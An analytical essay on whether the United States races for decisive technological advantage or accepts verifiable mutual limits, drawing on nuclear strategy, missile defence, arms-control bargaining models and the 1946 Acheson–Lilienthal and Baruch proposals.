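# When the United States races for technological advantage and when it accepts mutual limits

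## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

For about a century, the United States has faced the same choice whenever a rival might acquire a powerful new technology. It can race, which means speeding up or enlarging a programme to get or stay ahead, or it can agree to mutual limits, under which each side restricts its own weapons or programmes in return for its rivals doing the same. It raced to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War and to put astronauts on the moon before the Soviet Union. It also signed treaties that capped battle fleets, ended its nuclear tests in the atmosphere and, for thirty years, ruled out a missile defence of the whole country.

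In a common account of this record, the United States races for a technology that promises decisive advantage, and it will not stay vulnerable to a rival when it could defend itself. Decisive advantage means a lead so large that its holder could get its way by force or threat and rivals could not stop it. The claim is also relevant to "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed this form of deterrence.

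Historians have told versions of the same story. Chace and Carr, in *America Invulnerable* (1988), traced a drive for absolute security from the British burning of Washington in the War of 1812 to the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in 1983. Franklin, in *War Stars*, wrote a cultural history of the American attachment to superweapons. A review in the Los Angeles Times, *The Imperial End Game* (1988), identified a weakness in such arguments. Officials did not routinely invoke absolute security, and Chace and Carr inferred the idea from the record. A motive inferred from a set of decisions cannot explain those decisions. A fair test has to settle in advance what the United States would do if the claim were true and what it would do if not.

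### Two claims in one

The claim joins a statement about racing to a statement about defence, and either could be true without the other.

The racing claim is the simpler one to check, by identifying technologies that American leaders thought would bring decisive advantage and seeing whether they raced for them. The test depends on what leaders believed at the time, because sometimes no rival was racing. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes two such cases. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb did so because they feared a German one, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. In the late 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental missiles, but the official estimate of 1961 gave it four, against about forty American ones. Both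 cases fit the racing claim. Evidence against it would be a case where leaders thought they could gain a decisive lead and slowed down anyway.

The defence claim is harder to test because of the words "when it could". Read literally, it covers only cases where a defence is possible. But people who hold it mean that the availability of a defence explains what the United States does, so they would expect the country to accept vulnerability when it has no workable defence. A long period of vulnerability is therefore evidence against the claim only if a workable defence was available.

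*Vulnerability is No Virtue and Defense is No Vice* (Costlow, 2022) quotes a 1969 passage in which the strategist Donald Brennan described the difference. For about a decade, Brennan wrote, the governing logic had been that "since we could not defend, we had to deter". Some Americans had since reversed this to "since we must deter, we cannot defend". The defence claim fits a country that reasons in the first way, because it is waiting for better technology. The claim is wrong about a country that reasons in the second way, because it would refuse a good defence even if one were available. The two kinds of country behave alike as long as no good defence exists.

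The informative cases are therefore those in which policy did not match feasibility. If the United States could have built a defence and chose not to, that counts directly against the claim. If it kept paying for a defence that had no prospect of working, the implication is less clear. The wish to escape vulnerability may run deeper than the claim allows, or something other than feasibility may have driven the spending.

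### The vocabulary of nuclear strategy

Most of the evidence and vocabulary concerns nuclear weapons. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) explained why owning bombs is not enough to deter an attack. Wohlstetter rejected one commentator's view that a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers could deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles, because the bombers would first have to survive. Even if they were kept at ten separate points in extremely strong shelters, the chance that one of them would survive the attack aimed at it was about one in a million. A second-strike force must also be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

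Missile submarines are the clearest example of a force built to survive an attack, because an enemy cannot target submarines it cannot find. In a speech on mutual deterrence as Secretary of Defense, McNamara (1967) counted 41 American Polaris submarines with 656 missile launchers, most of them hidden under the oceans at any given time.

Mutual vulnerability means that each side can devastate the other, whatever the other does first. The United States and the Soviet Union were mutually vulnerable by the end of the 1960s, because a surprise attack by either would have left the other with enough weapons to ruin the attacker. In a 1967 document published by the National Security Archive (2021), Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who advised on arms control, called mutual deterrence an "unpleasant code by which to live" but added that it had worked. A government can be in this condition without admitting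 it, and Brookings (2019) observed that Washington has long resisted acknowledging mutual vulnerability with China.

Counterforce is the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they are launched. A missile in a concrete silo doesn't move, so an accurate enough warhead can destroy it. If the same missile is on a truck, the attacker has to find it first. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that new technology is making arsenals harder to hide and protect, so a second-strike force can become more vulnerable if its owner does nothing.

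Damage limitation is the broader aim of reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do if deterrence failed to dissuade it from attacking. The means include counterforce, interception and civil defence such as shelters. According to Glaser and Fetter (2016), China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities in 2015, with the destructive power of 45 to 90 one-megaton warheads. By their figures, some 40 such warheads could kill a fifth of the American population. In the 1960s the Pentagon under McNamara had defined "assured destruction" as killing 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and wrecking half of Soviet industry. To keep China below that threshold, the United States needed to halve the force of a Chinese attack, which Glaser and Fetter judged well within its power at the time. But a fifth of the American population was more than sixty million people, so whether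 damage limitation has "succeeded" depends heavily on the level of harm chosen as the threshold.

Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Satellites can photograph missile silos, which are large and take months to dig, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries or what is growing in a laboratory's fermenter. When neither side can check, each has to worry that the other is cheating, which gives it a reason to cheat first.

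These terms help explain why people who want opposite policies both believe they have been losing the debate. Costlow wants a larger missile defence and complains that a Cold War view still dominates, in which American vulnerability is unavoidable and on balance good for deterrence. According to that view, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) describes it, a shield against a large nuclear power might provoke that power into building more missiles or striking first in a crisis. Glaser and Fetter, who want the United States to stop trying to escape Chinese retaliation, complain that during the Cold War it spent tremendous resources on being able to destroy Soviet nuclear forces long after it had any realistic chance of meaningfully limiting the damage.

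Both complaints can be fair, because stated policy and actual programmes diverged. According to Glaser and Fetter, the United States dropped damage limitation from its declared doctrine once it looked infeasible against Moscow, but kept working on a wide range of counterforce weapons. Sankaran (2025), in *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*, finds a similar gap in recent decades: official reviews said the country would rely on deterrence against Russia and China, while its interceptors and sensors kept improving. An official statement that accepts vulnerability is therefore weak evidence until it is checked against the budget.

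### What "feasible" can mean

The defence claim depends on feasibility, a word people use in at least three senses. All of them appear in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment of Reagan's missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative.

In one sense a defence is feasible if it works in tests, meaning that the radar detects the missile and the interceptor hits it. The Office of Technology Assessment separated the question of whether engineers could combine promising components into a weapon, which range tests are better at answering, from the question of whether that weapon would work against an enemy doing its best to defeat it.

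A defence can pass its tests and still be too expensive compared with the weapons it must stop. The Reagan programme began by looking for defences that would be cheaper to deploy than the weapons needed to penetrate them. Strategists express this comparison as the cost-exchange ratio, the defender's cost of countering one more attacking weapon divided by the attacker's cost of adding it. Wohlstetter had already applied similar reasoning to scattering American bombers over more airfields. Each new base cost the United States far more than the enemy had to spend on the extra weapon needed to hit it. McNamara applied the idea to missile defence in 1967, in a speech reproduced in the University of Toronto Libraries' *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*. He argued that if the United States built a heavy nationwide system, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out.

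Leaders' promises and beliefs also need separate evidence, since a president can promise a missile shield that the president's own advisers doubt. Reagan asked in 1983 what would happen if Americans could destroy missiles "before they reached our own soil". The Office of Technology Assessment noted that protecting the whole population against a determined Soviet effort did not appear to be a goal of the programme that followed. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* quotes President Trump as speaking of destroying "any missile launched against the United States, anytime, anywhere". By contrast, the State Department's Office of the Historian records widespread agreement inside the government of the mid-1960s that a missile defence could not fully protect the country.

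In the strict sense, a feasible defence must both work and have a cost advantage. Even under this definition, specialists disagree about particular cases. Glaser and Fetter doubt that the United States can keep a useful damage-limitation capability against China for long. Green and Long reply in *To the Editors* that keeping one in an extended arms race is far more plausible than Glaser and Fetter allow.

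An invented case shows how much the choice of sense matters. Suppose a country faces a rival with 100 missiles. The country's interceptors hit nine times out of ten in tests and cost $30 million each, and it buys 200 of them, two for every missile. If misses are independent, about one missile in a hundred gets through. Now the rival builds another 100 missiles at $20 million each, for $2 billion, a step it can repeat whenever it likes. To restore its protection, the defender must buy 200 more interceptors, for $6 billion. If it does not, it has one interceptor per missile and about 20 missiles get through.

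If the country cancels the system after seeing these numbers, whether that refutes the claim depends on what "feasible" means. If it means that the interceptor works in tests, the country has rejected a feasible defence and the claim is false. If the defence must also be cost-effective, the cancellation fits the claim. If "feasible" means that the president believes the defence will work, the cancellation refutes the claim only if the president sincerely believed that. Someone who can switch between these meanings from case to case can make the claim fit any outcome.

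### Kinds of restraint

"Restraint" also needs a careful definition, because a country may give up a weapon alone, without asking for anything in return. Safeguard, a small missile-defence system with nuclear-armed interceptors, is a possible example. The United States fielded it briefly in the 1970s before abandoning it, according to RAND's *'House of Dynamite' and Where U.S. Missile Defense Goes from Here* (2025), which mentions its lack of precision guidance and the controversy around it. But a country loses little by abandoning a weapon of doubtful value, so any such case should be judged by what leaders thought they were losing.

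Agreeing to limits with a rival is a bargain in which each side accepts restrictions in return for restrictions on the other. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence sites each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one each. Such a treaty can still leave plenty of room to compete in areas it does not cover.

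Holding an advantage without using it is a separate matter. From 1945 to 1949 the United States alone had atomic bombs, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. By Glaser and Fetter's account, the United States also had a damage-limitation advantage over China for decades. Such cases are relevant to how much to fear an American lead, but they provide very little evidence about racing, since a country can race to get a weapon first and then not use it.

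The cases span roughly a century, from the naval treaties of the 1920s to the Golden Dome missile shield. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) describes Golden Dome as the boldest missile defense effort since Reagan's.

| Technology | Years | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| Warships | 1921–1936 | The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agree to limit their battleships |
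| Atomic and hydrogen bombs | 1945–1955 | Washington proposes international control in 1946; President Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 |
| Air defence | 1950s | The United States builds radar lines and interceptor bases against Soviet bombers |
| Space | 1957–1969 | President Kennedy sets the goal of a moon landing in 1961; a 1967 treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Nuclear tests | 1958–1999 | A 1963 treaty permits only underground tests; the Senate rejects a complete ban in 1999 |
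| Missile defence, early systems | 1967–1976 | McNamara announces a deployment in 1967; President Nixon signs the treaty limiting it in 1972 |
| Biological weapons | 1969–1975 | Nixon renounces them in 1969; a treaty opened for signature in 1972 bans them |
| Nuclear forces under arms control | 1969–1991 | Washington signs limits on missile launchers while improving accuracy and adding warheads |
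| Missile defence, later systems | 1983–2026 | Reagan starts a research programme in 1983; the United States leaves the treaty in 2002; Trump orders what becomes Golden Dome in 2025 |

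## Three explanations of when the United States races

The common claim does not explain why a country bent on superiority would ever sign a treaty. A fuller version, which can be called the advantage view, is that the United States seeks superiority and protection whenever technology allows, and signs limits that favour it. Two main views compete with this one. On the bargain view, the country accepts limits when it cannot escape vulnerability and can catch a rival cheating. On the domestic view, the decision depends on fear, prestige, Congress, public opinion and rivalry between the armed services, and strategic arguments mostly serve to justify it.

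A single decision can fit all three explanations. A president might want a weapon, lack the votes to pay for it, and sign a treaty against it that happens to be verifiable by satellite. The important difference between the explanations is therefore what each one rules out.

### The advantage view

The United States and the Soviet Union kept racing even after each could destroy the other. Nuclear weapons ought to have made their rivalry less intense, because a country that can devastate any attacker has little need to match that attacker weapon for weapon. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Lieber and Press try to explain why the race continued.

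Lieber and Press use "stalemate" for the condition in which neither side can disarm the other. According to a review from Air University Press, they argue that stalemate is hard to achieve and doesn't necessarily last. The chapter *Escaping Stalemate* explains that rivalry would fade only if nobody could reverse a stalemate once it was reached. Since new technology can expose a hidden force, a cautious government keeps improving its own protection and looking for ways to threaten the other side's weapons. Lieber and Press therefore advise the United States to improve its counterforce and avoid reducing its arsenal.

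Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) applies similar reasoning to American policy in the later Cold War. Green argues against a theory he calls "Pure MAD", after mutual assured destruction. He writes that it "drains all competition out of the international system", a line Sarkar quotes in Mahnken and Sarkar's *Book Review Roundtable*. Green argues that American leaders did not believe this theory. In his account, they thought the nuclear balance could still shift and that the United States would do better competing on quality, such as missile accuracy, than on numbers.

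Maurer (2018) shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that treaties can be consistent with this view. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each based on a different idea of what causes war. People who blame arms makers and military lobbies want disarmament. People who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, which means restricting those weapons and leaving retaliatory forces alone. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, and use treaties to restrain the aggressor while peaceful states stay ahead. He finds that American leaders privately judged proposals by the relative advantage each side would gain.

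Maurer offers several reasons a rival might sign such a treaty. The rival might not see what it is giving up. Its leader might be weak at home and need an agreement, which is how some observers explain Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the 1980s. Each side might gain in a different area, as in 1922, when the United States got a larger battle fleet than Japan and Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. Or the two sides might be acting on different predictions about the future. People who seek advantage therefore treat agreements as temporary and expect to leave once the terms stop helping them. Some Pentagon supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defence thought this way, and backed low limits after Congress turned against a large American system. Other officials backed the treaty for the sake of stability, so Maurer's evidence supports advantage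 as one motive among several. He thinks the mixture of motives explains why the treaty lasted.

If the advantage view is right, the United States will race for any technology that its leaders think decisive. It will propose limits mainly where a rival is ahead or catching up, or where Congress will not pay for the American programme. It will shift effort into whatever a treaty leaves open, and leave the treaty when the forbidden technology matures. The plainest refutation would be a case in which American leaders gave up a weapon or defence that they thought useful and in which they expected to keep a lead. A historian has to judge a treaty's terms by what officials thought before they signed it, since almost any agreement can look favourable in hindsight.

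Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, says that Green's project depends on a straw man of the theory. A review by Craig and Amadae, *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021), rejects the idea that nuclear weapons work much like conventional ones, because nuclear weapons can end civilisation and so put both sides at a shared risk. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of four books critical of the theory, finds two reasons for restraint in the books' own arguments: leaders of mutually vulnerable states still fear stumbling into escalation, and the pressure to compete is much weaker for some nuclear states than for others.

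Lieber and Press defend the advantage view, but their article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* contains the evidence hardest to reconcile with it. They accepted that the link between nuclear weapons and stalemate was real in the later decades of the Cold War, when neither superpower could expect to disarm the other. If so, the United States spent money on counterforce in the 1970s and 1980s to seek an advantage it could not get. The advantage view can explain this spending only if American leaders believed they could get it.

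### The bargain view

Robert Jervis argued for one of the opposing school's conclusions in "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter", an article that H-Diplo (2025), a forum for diplomatic historians, lists among the school's founding texts. The reasoning starts from what Jervis called the security dilemma. A country that arms only for its own safety can frighten its neighbours, who arm in turn, and everyone ends up less safe. The spiral is worst when attacking is easier than defending. It eases when defending is easier and each country can see that its neighbours are buying defensive weapons.

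Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive." A second-strike force protects its owner by threatening punishment, so a submarine missile aimed at cities counts as defensive. An interceptor, or a warhead accurate enough to destroy a silo, counts as offensive because it threatens the other side's ability to retaliate and gives that side a reason to fire first in a crisis. If neither country can escape retaliation, weapons built to escape it are wasted at best, and both countries gain by limiting them. Charles Glaser, whom the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes, uses the term suboptimal arming for a buildup "poorly matched to its security environment."

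The bargain view largely describes what a sensible government would do, and the title of Jervis's 1984 book, *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*, suggests he thought Washington fell far short of that. The view can predict American behaviour only if leaders recognise that they are in a stalemate. It must also explain why leaders who do recognise this sign so few treaties.

### How much inspection a deal can bear

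*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why countries so often refuse to let inspectors in. Two rivals who can foresee where a race will leave them could agree on that outcome and save the money. Fear of cheating seems to be the obstacle, and a country that wants to prove its good faith could ease that fear by accepting inspections.

In the model, country B might arm and country A tries to find out. They divide something in dispute, worth 1 in every period, and each period runs as follows:

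1. A makes B an offer, or takes a costly action that ends the bargaining, such as war, sanctions or a buildup of its own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in arms at a cost of $k$. With probability $\lambda$ the investment succeeds, and A learns of it at once.
4. If the investment fails, A still detects the attempt with probability $\tau$, which is higher when B is open to monitoring. A never gets a false alarm.

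In a deal, A gives B a larger share and B stays unarmed. If A discovers that B has cheated, the two go back to racing or fighting. A deal can hold B to its word if

$$\delta[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k$$

where $S$ is what the two save by avoiding a race or a war, $G$ is what B would gain by becoming armed, and $\delta$, a little below 1, discounts the next period. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most that A can offer B as a reward, multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light. The lowest $\tau$ that satisfies the condition is the transparency requirement.

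Openness has a price, though. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. A deal with inspections must therefore meet a security requirement as well:

$$1+\delta X-k+\delta(V+\lambda G)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

$X$ is what A could get from a conflict after its inspectors have looked around, $V$ is what B gets if the deal collapses while it is unarmed, and the right side is the value of everything in dispute, now and later. The left side is the sum of what each side could get by openly breaking the deal, A by attacking and B by expelling the inspectors and arming. If that sum exceeds the value of what is in dispute, no division satisfies both. A deal with inspections therefore requires transparency between a minimum and a maximum level, and the sides can make one only if the minimum is below the maximum.

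A hypothetical example shows how tight this can be. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9, so the whole dispute is worth 10. A conflict would leave A with 5 and B with 4, and arming would raise B's 4 to 8. Arming costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. A must then detect about 61 per cent of failed attempts, or about 85 per cent if arming succeeds one time in four. The deal also fails if inspections raise what A could get from a conflict from 5 to more than about 5.3.

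Coe and Vaynman make three predictions. If one side's own spies and satellites are good enough to verify compliance, the two sides make a deal without inspections. If they are not, but inspections would reveal little else of military use, the deal includes inspections. If inspections are needed but would reveal too much, there is no deal.

In the model, if monitoring revealed no secrets, a deal would always be possible, even over a decisive weapon that B could acquire quickly and A could answer only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would see B's cheating at once and respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. The advantage view, by contrast, implies that a larger potential advantage makes a deal less likely.

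Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of their cases. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, while the CIA, which was trying to get him overthrown, had infiltrated the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt.

The United States has faced the same problem as B. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but also expose more American secrets. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 relied partly on a sensor at a missile plant, which showed whether a departing missile was a banned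 type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman also answer the other two views. They argue that even a government that believes in superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so the belief alone cannot block a deal. Domestic hawks, in their view, win arguments over treaties because the available inspections really are inadequate. The first reply depends on the model's strong assumption that both sides know everything except whether B has secretly invested. Real governments disagree about who would win a race, and if both expect to win, there may be no division they would both accept, however good the inspections.

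### Which technologies allow a deal

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that two variables make some technologies easier to inspect than others. The first is whether an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on the technology's physical features, how its makers develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. The second is how widely the military and the civilian economy use it. An inspector in a drone factory might learn about much of a country's industry, while an inspector in a nuclear fuel plant learns little about its tanks.

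| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Few obstacles to a deal: long-range missiles after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Deals rely on intelligence or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Deals need a narrow scope or intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate: nuclear materials, chemical weapons | A "dead zone" with almost no deals: cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology after 1953, space technology after 1970 |

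They tested this on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. The dead zone contains one agreement, the treaty banning biological weapons. They count it as support for the theory because the treaty had serious verification problems. This reading is generous, since the theory predicts that states will not reach agreements in the dead zone.

The two studies also disagree about an important case, although Vaynman co-wrote both. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Washington insisted on inspections, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By 1972 they had agreed to limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for weapons and spacecraft. Later its missiles went into silos, while its space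 rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads. American intelligence used such differences to tell the two apart in a 1971 estimate. Either explanation fits the bargain view, but if Vaynman and Volpe are right, better surveillance alone may not have been enough.

The bargain view would be wrong if the United States regularly refused to limit weapons that offered no escape from vulnerability, even when it could safely verify the limits. It would also be wrong if the country accepted limits that required significant sacrifices and that it could not verify.

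The weakest point of Coe and Vaynman's model may be enforcement. In the model, detection deters cheating only because punishment follows, but the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington "typically is loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance". If that is right, better monitoring deters less cheating than the model implies. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further and argues that meaningful agreement is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international order and its rivals want to overturn it. Coe and Vaynman would reply that a rival's aims do not matter if monitoring is good enough, but that reply also assumes that someone acts on what the monitors find.

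### The domestic view

Herbert York ran the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory and then the Pentagon's research programme. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970) he argued that American decisions had set the pace for most steps in the arms race, and that engineers, contractors and officers with projects to sell had frightened the country with exaggerated threats.

The supposed Soviet lead in missiles in the late 1950s fits York's description. The Army and the Navy dissented from the alarming estimates, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but their objections had little effect. Each service's estimate matched its interests, since the Air Force stood to gain most from a missile buildup and the other two services competed with it for money.

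James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018) describes how presidents handled such pressures when their private beliefs about nuclear superiority differed from what Congress and the public wanted to hear. Domestic pressure can lead to treaties as well as weapons. President Johnson sought a joint limit on missile defence partly because, by Maurer's account, he feared that conservatives would punish him for holding back alone.

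Not all of Cameron's work supports a domestic explanation. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that Washington and Moscow used the arms talks both to seek stability and to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both feared such challenges could draw them into war with each other. Some scholars explain the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in a similar way. This motive does not fit easily into any of the three explanations.

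The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart studies status and humiliation between states. By her reasoning, governments also compete for prestige, through achievements that show the world who is ahead. A moon landing could be worth racing for even if it brought no military lead, and a public humiliation could start a race that a quiet technical setback would not.

If domestic pressures determine when the United States races, races should begin after public shocks and around elections and budget fights, even when the technology has not changed. The armed services should run overlapping programmes, and programmes should continue after losing their original purpose. This explanation would be doubtful if presidents of both parties, under very different public moods, kept making the same choice whenever the technical facts were the same. Its weakness is that it includes so many possible causes (fear,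 prestige, the services, Congress and the public) that one will nearly always fit the outcome. For the explanation to be useful, analysts need to specify the cause and the direction of its effect in advance.

### Do arms races follow an action-reaction pattern?

In the 1980s Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield compared the arms race to Newton's third law of motion, in which every action brings an equal and opposite reaction. The comparison implies that if the United States stops building weapons, its rivals will stop too.

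In *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a National Institute study, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) set out to refute this. They found no evidence that American restraint had brought restraint in return. Many of the former officials they interviewed cited Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". The study also quotes a 1969 estimate that Soviet spending on strategic forces had reached $16–18 billion a year and was rising sharply, while American spending had fallen to $8–9 billion.

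Supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defence expected it to remove the Soviet Union's reason for adding offensive missiles. At a symposium on the study, Payne (2021), citing the Soviet general Nikolai Detinov, said the treaty instead freed money for a new generation of missiles with several warheads each. Trachtenberg told the same audience that the greatest growth in Soviet offensive power came after the treaty, and that Russia agreed to deep cuts when the United States withdrew from it three decades later. He also quoted a 1972 RAND study by Andrew Marshall, which found no "clear-cut, well-documented rapid action-reaction cycle". The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) similarly says that Russia and China began expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernisation.

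This evidence rules out a mechanical action-reaction theory, but a looser one might still hold. Blair, Sleight and Foley, whom the study quotes as opponents, write of an action-reaction cycle, but they describe surplus American forces as giving rivals "incentives and possible justification" for large arsenals. That is a claim about pressure, and it leaves room for other causes. Trachtenberg and colleagues also accept that the superpowers influenced each other. They cite an official history that found "complex patterns of mutual influence", and a 1995 study for the Pentagon in which the Soviet Union responded to American technical advances while its own defence industry drove the number of weapons it built.

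The treaty example is also weaker than it looks. McNamara's 1967 prediction was about how Moscow would respond to a large American shield, which the United States never built, so the Soviet buildup after 1972 doesn't test it. Payne also accepts half of the pattern, that the United States reacts to its opponents, when he says that American programmes since the 1960s "were reactions to opponents' armaments programs", and much of his disagreement is about who started it.

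The dispute matters less for choosing among the three views than its intensity suggests. The bargain view implies that a rival will cheat unless someone is watching, so it doesn't depend on the rival returning unilateral restraint. The evidence about Soviet industry supports a domestic explanation of Soviet behaviour, not of American behaviour. The dispute matters most for the advantage view, because a country that builds in response to a rival may fear falling behind without particularly hoping for a decisive lead. Either motive can lead a country to build the same missile, so only records of what officials feared or hoped for can distinguish them.

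### The questions that separate the views

Five questions about the record divide the three views most clearly.

| Question | Advantage view | Bargain view | Domestic view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the United States do with its early nuclear lead? | Tried to keep and extend it | Offered to trade it for limits that it could check | Expanded it when alarm at home made money available |
| Why did it limit missile defence in 1972? | The defence on offer was poor, and the treaty held Moscow back in the meantime | Leaders saw no escape from vulnerability and could check the limits | Congress and the public turned against the system |
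| Did limits end the search for advantage? | No, it moved to whatever the treaties left open | Largely, once leaders accepted mutual vulnerability | It rose and fell with budgets, elections and service interests |
| What drove the space race? | The military value of rockets and satellites | Each side's inability to trust or check the other | Prestige, and alarm after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite |
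| Did it ever give up a weapon that its leaders thought useful? | No | Yes, where rivals did the same and each could check | Yes, where the weapon became a political burden |

The decision on missile defence will be the hardest to assign to one explanation, because the defence was poor, satellites were capable and Congress was hostile, all at the same time. The order of events can help separate these causes. The domestic explanation is weaker if officials had decided that defence was hopeless before Congress objected. Evidence that they changed their minds about the treaty as interceptors improved would support the advantage explanation.

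On the last question, one clear case of a president giving up a weapon would seriously weaken the advantage view, provided that military officers and presidential advisers had valued the weapon beforehand.

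## Nuclear weapons from monopoly to hydrogen bomb, 1945–1955

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its national product was also about three times the Soviet Union's, according to *The Foundations of a New World Order*, a chapter by the political scientist Mark Bell. The advantage view fits the years from 1950 onwards well. It fits the earlier years surprisingly badly, given that the United States has never had a clearer lead in a weapon that its main rival wanted.

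### Why the Manhattan Project outlasted the German threat

The American bomb project began as a race against Germany. German chemists had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might turn the discovery into a weapon. Roosevelt committed the country to a full effort in late 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible.

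The threat of a German bomb disappeared well before the American one was ready. In November 1944 an American intelligence team read captured papers in Strasbourg and found that German scientists were nowhere near a weapon. Germany surrendered the next May, two months before the first test in New Mexico. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but almost no one else did.

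The leaders of the Manhattan Project had never aimed only to match Hitler. Bell writes that they wanted a usable weapon that could affect the outcome of the war, and that they meant to drop it on German or Japanese cities. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan. Officials expected to have to justify the project's cost of some $2 billion to Congress, and the bomb offered a way to end the war without invading Japan or needing Soviet help.

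The decision to continue building the bomb is weaker evidence for the racing claim than the decision to start. A country in a total war will finish almost any weapon that might shorten the war, whether or not anyone else is building one, so peacetime policy is a better test of the claim.

### What the United States offered in 1946

At first, some officials tried to use the monopoly as a bargaining tool. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would pull an atomic bomb out of his "hip pocket" (Battle 2026, *Atomic Cowboys*). By December Byrnes was backing a plan to put atomic energy under international control. He had realised that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), a study of the American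 proposals and why they failed.

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which recruited consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. The most influential consultant was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), appeared in March and is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

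The consultants first looked for a system of inspection, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* ruled out "any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard" while nations kept atomic energy in their own hands. A plant that makes fuel for a power station also completes much of the work needed to make a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge its owner's intentions. The report proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Inspection would then become much easier, because any such plant under national control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

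President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch's speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but reduced its role in mining and added penalties. Taken together, the two documents set out roughly this order:

1. During the negotiations, the United States would release enough theory for other governments to judge the plan. Acheson's committee thought that this might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.
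2. Once governments had ratified a treaty, the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
3. The Authority would take over the American plants that made bomb material, and would build others abroad so that no country had a large advantage if the system collapsed.
4. When the controls were working and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them.

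Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for anyone who built a bomb, separated bomb material, seized a plant, obstructed the Authority or ran a dangerous project without a licence. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He argued that speed mattered because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

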